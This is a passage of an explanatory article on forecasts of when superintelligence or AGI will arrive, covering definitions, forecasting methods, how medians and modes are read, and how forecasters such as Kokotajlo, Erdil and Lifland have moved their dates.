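# Superintelligence within five years or ten: why near-term and longer-term AI forecasts differ

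## What counts as superintelligence, and how is a date for it forecast?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company executives and specialist forecasters have estimated when it will be built, and their dates range from 2027 to the next century.

People who study the question closely disagree about as much as everyone else. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026). Part of that thirteen-year gap reflects a dispute about how AI progress works. Part of it arises because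 superintelligence and full automation are different events, and because a median can be years away from the date a forecaster thinks most likely.

Many of the nearest dates come from people who fear that such a system would escape human control. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small community whose premises are still hotly contested. It also reports that their worst fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years.

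### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all cognitive work about as well as people do, but that definition is loose. In *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the definition in the title and gives such AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. Stricter definitions produce far later dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

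Superintelligence sits above AGI, though how far above depends on the author. The AI Futures Project reserves the word for an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Put the median professional at 0 on some scale of ability and the best human at 10. The ordinary definition is met at 11, and the AI Futures Project's only at 30. (Nobody has such a scale, of course, which is one reason to treat dates for this milestone as rough.)

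Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It changes society or the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent if a merely competent system were cheap and widely used. A superintelligence might also transform very little for a while if its developer never released it.

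### The milestones in between

Most forecasters who expect superintelligence soon expect AI to take over AI research first. AI would develop better AI, which would then be even better at AI research, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. If the loop compresses many years of progress into a short time, forecasters call it an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project has defined stages in this process, and many other writers now use its names for them.

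The automated coder comes first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as a coding AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human programmers if it had to give up one or the other. This definition avoids an argument over whether a human still does the last one or two per cent of the work.

Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what to learn from the results, a skill forecasters call "research taste". An AI that matches the top human researcher in taste, and can also do the coding, is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again describe this as a choice between staffs, in which a company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

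The next milestone after the SAR is the Superintelligent AI Researcher, which beats the company's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median one. Like the SAR, it is defined only by AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the general milestone, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is superintelligence in the ordinary sense, but the AI Futures Project uses the word for a later milestone with a higher bar.

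The step from SAR to TED-AI is the most doubtful. An AI could be very good at improving AI and still lack what it needs to outdo surgeons or diplomats. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually dispute this step, because they think progress would have to wait for data from fields outside AI research. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. In November 2026 its forecasters thought a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, but they gave TED-AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. So their headline forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 was a stronger claim about AI research than about superintelligence, although Tadepalli summarizes it as superintelligence in 2027.

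### Large language models and the current paradigm

Forecasters extrapolate from large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, which a developer trains to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. To predict well, the network must learn grammar, facts and some of the reasoning recorded in the text. The developer then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results, such as code that passes its tests. Models trained this way can work through many intermediate steps before they answer. With access to tools, they can also search the web or write and run programs.

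The "current paradigm" is this recipe with more computing power ("compute"), more data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but no new basic method of learning. Whether it can reach AGI is an open question. The AI Futures Project's list of things it might lack includes common sense, original thinking and continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning after training ends. Kokotajlo is generally unimpressed by such lists, but he wrote in December 2025 that two of the gaps seemed plausible to him, continual learning and the amount of data models need to learn something.

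The boundary between the LLM paradigm and a new one is blurry. If a company found a way for an LLM to learn continually, some people would say that paradigm had succeeded, and others would say a new one had replaced it.

### Where the dates come from

Forecasters can't directly measure the distance to superintelligence, so they extend a trend in something they can count, or they survey people. Survey answers can depend on how the question is framed as well as on the definition used. In the 2023 survey, answers shifted a great deal depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

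One way to forecast a date is to extrapolate AI revenue. The AI Futures Project estimated in late 2025 that frontier AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year and that this was growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The project admits the method is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gives it a little weight because AI could in principle do everything. An older method is to estimate how much compute it would take to match the human brain, and then when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known recent version, gave a median of 2050.

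The AI Futures Project's own model starts instead from AI performance on coding tasks. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. The model extends the trend in task length to the automated coder, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and for AI's contribution to its own development. The project says that some of the inputs are measurements and the rest are intuitive guesses.

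Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his preferred settings in December 2025 and got a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding. He then used his judgement again to move that date to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model leaves out.

### "Superintelligence in 2025" and "five years away"

"Superintelligence in 2025" can refer to forecasts that superintelligence would arrive that year, which have failed, or to forecasts made in 2025 about a later year, most of which are still open.

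A forecast of "five years away" also needs its date. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI "within the next 5 years", which means by spring 2030. Anyone who repeats the phrase in December 2026 without its date moves the deadline to December 2031, even though the forecasts themselves haven't changed. The phrase also gives only an outer limit, and some of these people had earlier dates in mind. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought there might be only two to three years left until AI surpassed almost all humans at almost everything. Erdil's own median was about 20 years until full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045.

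The forecast horizon is the time between the day a forecast is made and the date it names. Two forecasts made at different times can have the same horizon but name different years, so using calendar years ("by the end of 2030") avoids confusion.

### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A careful forecast is a spread of probability over possible dates, and a person's "timeline" in this literature means that whole spread. Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, believes the following:

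| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 5% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, but this forecaster thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive that year, because its chance of doing so is only 20%. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Here it is the end of 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. An average date would be no help, because it has no finite value if there is any chance that superintelligence never arrives.

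If 2027 passes without superintelligence and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 becomes 30 divided by 80, or 37.5%, so the median moves to some point after 2030. The forecaster's underlying view has not changed, so a later median is not by itself a sign of faulty reasoning.

Real timeline forecasts tend to have a long tail on the late side, since arrival cannot come before today but could be very far off. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of arrival at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so the later half of his distribution is spread over decades. A single year doesn't show this spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead, for example that surveyed experts put the chance of feasible full automation at 20% by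 2048 and 80% by 2103.

*AI 2027* is the best-known example of readers taking a modal year for a prediction. The scenario describes AI development period by period, with the decisive acceleration in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had already written in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that presented the scenario, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The other authors' medians were later still, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying.

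Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly one outcome in five would be that fast or faster. This matches the weight given to 2027 in the table above. The misunderstanding was still predictable, because the title is a year and most people who heard of the scenario never read the notes. The team has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

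### Conditions and consequences

Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues made their November 2026 forecast for the SAR "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Kokotajlo attached a similar condition to his warnings in the conversation with Erdil. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose the table's forecast assumes no slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes arrival past 2030, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 35% (70% of 50%). The median is then later than 2030, even though no technical assumption has changed.

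Conditions also make forecasts harder to score. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 that assumes no slowdown has not failed if governments or companies do slow down and superintelligence doesn't arrive that year.

Forecasts can also differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how likely a condition is. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if there is a "software-only singularity", in which advances in AI speed up further AI research without needing more chips. Erdil could accept Davidson's figure and still expect a much later date, since he gives the condition only a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

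The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a reversal of *AI 2027*. According to the project, the American and Chinese governments in the story delay superintelligence until 2040, and it would have arrived in 2030 without their action. The scenario's 2040 date is unrelated to Erdil's 2040, which is the median of a forecast.

Finally, an AI may be able to do something well before that ability changes the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI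 as able to automate all white-collar work, so the date they give for it is when AI has that ability. Employers would still have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it.

Alexander forecasts AGI separately from job replacement. He gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A commenter who wanted to bet against him understood his central estimate for replacement to be that AI will do half of all knowledge jobs less than ten years after AGI appears. On that reading, AGI could arrive in 2027 and most knowledge workers could still have their jobs in the early 2030s.

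## What became of the forecasts that named 2025, and how have the dates moved since?

Forecasters were predicting dates for human-level machines long before language models existed. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, no machine was close to doing this. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, claimed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date is still about four years away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029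 and a much larger transformation to come in 2045, both of which are still in the future.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 statements about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the statement. People may be choosing dates that are near enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold them to the prediction.

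Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. In 2016, AI Impacts traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had read a column as marking experts when it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they accepted the correction. Their finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead doesn't depend on that column, but it has another weakness, because someone who expects AI in 20 years is more likely to publish a date than someone who expects it in 150. The forecasts now in dispute don't fit the old pattern, since anyone who names 2027 or 2030 will probably live to see whether the date was right.

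### The claims about 2025

In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. It is also hard to evaluate because Musk gave no test. If he meant that a model would know more facts than any one person, the claim was arguably true before he made it. Most people took him to mean that AI would outdo any person at every task, which was false by a wide margin. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) recalls that the best models of 2025 had become much better at maths, logic and coding but still couldn't be relied on to book a flight or organise an event.

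Musk kept his claim but moved its date from 2025 to 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). At Davos in January 2026 he then said "by year-end", which is now weeks away. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecast, one of the nearest-term that anyone defends in detail, was for superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

In a November 2024 interview, Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered AGI, then said he was expecting a child and was more excited about that. Many people reported the first answer as a forecast. It may have been one, or it may have been a joke or just a description of what he was working on. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and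 no model of 2025 came close to that. Altman had written in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be 2030 to 2032.

He made a more testable prediction in January 2025, in the post where he said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The prediction was about half right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, while general personal-assistant agents struggled to find users. It also cites a randomized trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

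Forecasts with a definite test are easier to settle. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize) in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks both forecasts false.

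The bad misses about 2025 came from people who jumped from rapid model improvement to a date for AGI. Enthusiasts did much better on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which people forecast the year's progress. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by December, and it reached 81%. They expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, their benchmark forecasts were about right on average.

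### Shorter, longer, shorter again

OpenAI's o1 and o3, which appeared in late 2024, were the first reasoning models, meaning LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They could do many things that earlier models could not. Developers had trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly maths and code. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, just as training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to nearly everything users asked for. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually one of the more cautious company heads, put AGI three to five years away.

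Not everyone moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its forecasters' medians over the years. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, persuaded by an argument that Lifland was developing. The argument starts with an estimate of when AI will max out the benchmarks for research work, then adds time for everything those benchmarks leave out. Lifland's own median for AGI moved earlier, from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025.

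In the second half of 2025 the mood reversed, because the hoped-for carry-over mostly hadn't happened. Analysts also worked out that, by 80,000 Hours' account, over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Developers could go from no thinking time to a minute of it, but the world didn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use, so this looked like a one-off gain.

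Reinforcement learning also turned out to use compute inefficiently. A model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps had helped or hurt. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient, per unit of compute, as learning to predict text. Meanwhile, AI was changing workplaces much less than its demonstrations had suggested. The AI Futures Project also found that its first forecasting model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Correcting this added one to two years to its forecast.

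80,000 Hours explained all this in January 2026, then added an update in February because the mood had reversed again. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Both models were much better at coding and at long unsupervised tasks, and both companies said the models had been instrumental in their own development. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system whose design her team had explored for a year.

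Some of the 2025 pessimism also looked excessive by then. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a price that looks prohibitive at launch soon drops. Ord's one-millionth figure was based on limited data about o1 and o3. Other researchers argued that reinforcement learning had made models capable of harder tasks. Older models had almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were given to think.

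The last and largest move came in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was also puzzled that it took a METR report to convince people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

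Opinion swung more than measured progress did. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5, which many commentators treated as proof of a stall, was in line with that faster trend. 80,000 Hours expected the February swing in opinion to overshoot too, but acknowledged that the models had become far more useful to paying customers.

### Do the dates recede?

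An old joke about AI is that it's always twenty years away. To test it, take two forecasts of the same event and divide the change in the predicted date by the time between them:

slippage = (new date − old date) ÷ (time between the forecasts)

A slippage of 1 means that arrival stays equally far off. At 0 the date holds still, and below 0 it is coming nearer.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions on which this can be worked out. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for a single system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well at school-leaving maths and learn an old Atari game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a much harder Turing test and also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it is partly a question about robots. Neither describes superintelligence.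 The crowd's median dates moved as follows:

| When the forecast stood | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The first entry comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the start-of-2025 and January 2026 entries come from 80,000 Hours, and the March 2026 entry comes from a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved. The rest are Metaculus's own figures.

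Other values for 2025 also circulate. One copy of the general AI question shows Metaculus at April 2030, and one copy of the weaker question shows it at November 2027. Both copies are probably older than they look, judging by their forecaster counts. The April 2030 copy lists 1,499 forecasters, but the general question had 1,741 in August 2025. The November 2027 copy lists 1,516, but the weaker question already had 1,554 in December 2024. People more often cause confusion by quoting one question's date as if it answered the other, and the two dates were about five years apart in August 2025.

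Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in 11 months, or about 1.5 months for each month that passed. The forecast date for the first general AI system moved only three months later in nearly a year, or about 0.3 months for each month that passed.

Slippage, the number of years a forecast date moves later for each year that passes, depends heavily on the starting point. In July 2023 the crowd expected weakly general AI in 30 months, and three years later the wait was 25 months, a slippage of about 0.9. At a slippage of 1, the wait would not have shortened at all. Between early 2020 and July 2023, however, the crowd's date moved about 25 years earlier, a slippage of about −7. For the general AI question, slippage was about 2.2 over the thirteen months to January 2026 and about −2.2 over the next six.

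A median forecast moves later whenever time passes without AGI arriving, so it can slip by a full year per year even if the forecaster made no mistake. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year always has a median wait of about three years, so the median date moves exactly one year later each year. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median can slip even faster.

This matters for the figure of 1.5. In August 2025 the crowd's forecast for weakly general AI put a quarter of its probability before January 2026, half before April 2027 and three-quarters before June 2030. By late July 2026, roughly 35 to 40% of that probability lay on dates that had already passed. Rescaling the rest, as in the worked example in the previous section, moves the median to about the middle of 2029, but the actual median was August 2028. The same calculation for the general AI question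 gives late 2033 or 2034, against an actual October 2032. (These estimates are rough, since they interpolate between quartiles and treat a changing crowd as one person.) The dates moved later on both questions, but by less than the passing of time alone would have moved them, which suggests that, if anything, the year's news made the crowd expect earlier arrival.

### The AI Futures Project's dates, milestone by milestone

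Individual forecasters' dates have moved more than the crowd's. These are the medians that the AI Futures Project gives for AGI, by which it means TED-AI:

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their dates for automating coding were earlier. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029.

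Press reports in January 2026 mixed these milestones up. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now set 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected to similar reports in several newspapers. The 2027 date was the scenario's, and so a most likely year, while the new dates came from a model run with every input at its median. The project's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters took the results for Kokotajlo's view, which appears to be how the 2034 figure arose. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, rather than the seven years suggested by comparing 2027 with 2034.

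That is still a large change for nine months, a slippage of around 3, but over a longer period the slippage disappears. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. His date later moved as early as 2027, and five years after the original forecast it was back at 2030, though the milestone isn't quite the same. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in January 2026, even though it moved later in late 2025.

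The project's April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the dates moved slightly earlier again in August. By then the forecasters were relying mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, was more cautious, giving an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

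The August update also changed what the dates mean. Some forecasters had allowed for a deliberate slowdown and others had not, so they agreed that from then on every forecast would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. This change may explain part of any difference between the earlier and later dates.

The November forecasts, for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and possibly TED-AI too, came only three months later.

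### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made quantitative predictions for 2025, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, compared them with events. The project gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario described. The overall pace was about 0.65. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a higher figure of 0.75, or 0.84 for the median, but seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on pace, so the project preferred to average by category.

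The scenario's worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's task time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory that fits the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published in April 2025, which contained an error.

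Most of the descriptive predictions held up. As predicted, agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. In the scenario, however, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the project judged the real lead to be two months at most. The scenario also had China gathering its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened by August.

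*AI 2027* reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the date to mid-2030.

The August regrading put the pace at 70 to 90%, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from a change of sample. The graders had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, so the two grades aren't directly comparable.

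The lowest mark in the February grading went to uplift in AI research, which was progressing at 17% of the scenario's pace. One of the graders explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. METR's November report covers almost the same quantity, the speed-up in AI progress that AI itself causes. If METR is right, Lifland wrote, that speed-up is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This measure did the most to bring the scenario's authors back to 2027.

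## Who expects superintelligence when, and how much of the gap is a matter of definition?

The AI Futures Project has returned to its forecast of 2027, which is at the early end of a range that still extends into the next century. Company heads mostly name dates close to 2027. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away. Ten months earlier he had said it could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether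 it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Sam Altman's recent statements are vaguer. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had already arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he told an Amazon conference that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" before 2028, Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reported. At the end of 2027, people will be able to argue either that this prediction came true or that it didn't.

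Dario Amodei's forecast is more definite but older. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, quotes Amodei's February 2025 prediction of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His company, Anthropic, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to make it precise enough to be proved wrong, and judges it unlikely to come true.

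Forecasts vary more among people who don't run AI companies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, disputes claims that AGI is already here. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events. It published the panel's latest forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

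| Who | Date of statement | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | None stated |
| Altman | December 2026 | Expectations of AI "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None stated; no date for superintelligence |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
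| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | No substantial slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
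| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | About ten years away | None stated |
| Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | No date; denied that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | The median assumes arrival before 2100 |
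| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

Almost all the rows concern different events, and the statements were made up to three years apart. The AI Impacts respondents answered before reasoning models existed, and the Institute's panel answered before METR's November report. Only Kokotajlo and Erdil gave probabilities for the same event at the same time. They have also argued about it for years, so they are the best pair to follow.

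### One disagreement, from 2023 to 2026

In *AI Timelines*, Habryka brought three forecasters together in 2023 for a three-hour written debate. They were Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI; and Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

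Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts were nine years apart, even though both used roughly the compute-based method of Cotra's 2020 report. Kokotajlo thought developers could train a model mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on long ones. Cotra expected developers to need bigger models and more tinkering, partly because models were still poor at picking up a new skill from examples. She had also noticed that good products were taking longer to appear than she had expected in 2021. Kokotajlo agreed, and now thought he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", but he thought correcting this mistake changed his forecast by only a few years.

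Erdil's 40-year estimate blended two views. He gave even odds that a compute-based model captured most of what mattered, and said he would agree with Cotra if he fully believed it. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it much later.

By 2025 he had brought his median for automating remote work forward to about 2045, and in November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, which is 23 years earlier than his answer in 2023. If "full automation" includes physical work, as the phrase suggests, it is a harder milestone than the one he started with, so his timeline has effectively shortened by more than 23 years. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2030 and has since returned roughly to his original date.

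The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts has shrunk from 36 years to about 13, but the ratio between their expected waits has hardly shrunk. In 2023, Erdil expected to wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo. Now Erdil expects to wait about 13 years and Kokotajlo one or two.

Patel, introducing the conversation, wrote that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but when Patel asked him, Kokotajlo made the narrower claim that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 and might come in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and today's weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, to "melt away". His answer is compatible with superintelligence in either 2027 or 2028.

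On the one question they both answered, an intelligence explosion before 2029, Patel reports that the two men agreed their probabilities weren't hugely different. A gap of thirty-odd percentage points can still put the medians more than a decade apart. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance before 2029 and thinks that, if nothing dramatic has happened by then, each later year adds about 2.5 points. It takes another twelve years to reach 50%, at the end of 2040. Someone who starts at 51% is there already. (This treats the explosion and full automation as one event, which they aren't, so it only shows how the arithmetic works.)

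They still dispute whether AI can make itself much better without more chips. Otherwise, Erdil doesn't sound very sceptical. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What wording does to a date

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is much smaller than the one AI Impacts found between forecasts for two milestones in a single survey. The 2023 survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and it drew about four times as many respondents as the previous year's 738. AI Impacts asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to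 do the work better and more cheaply than people.

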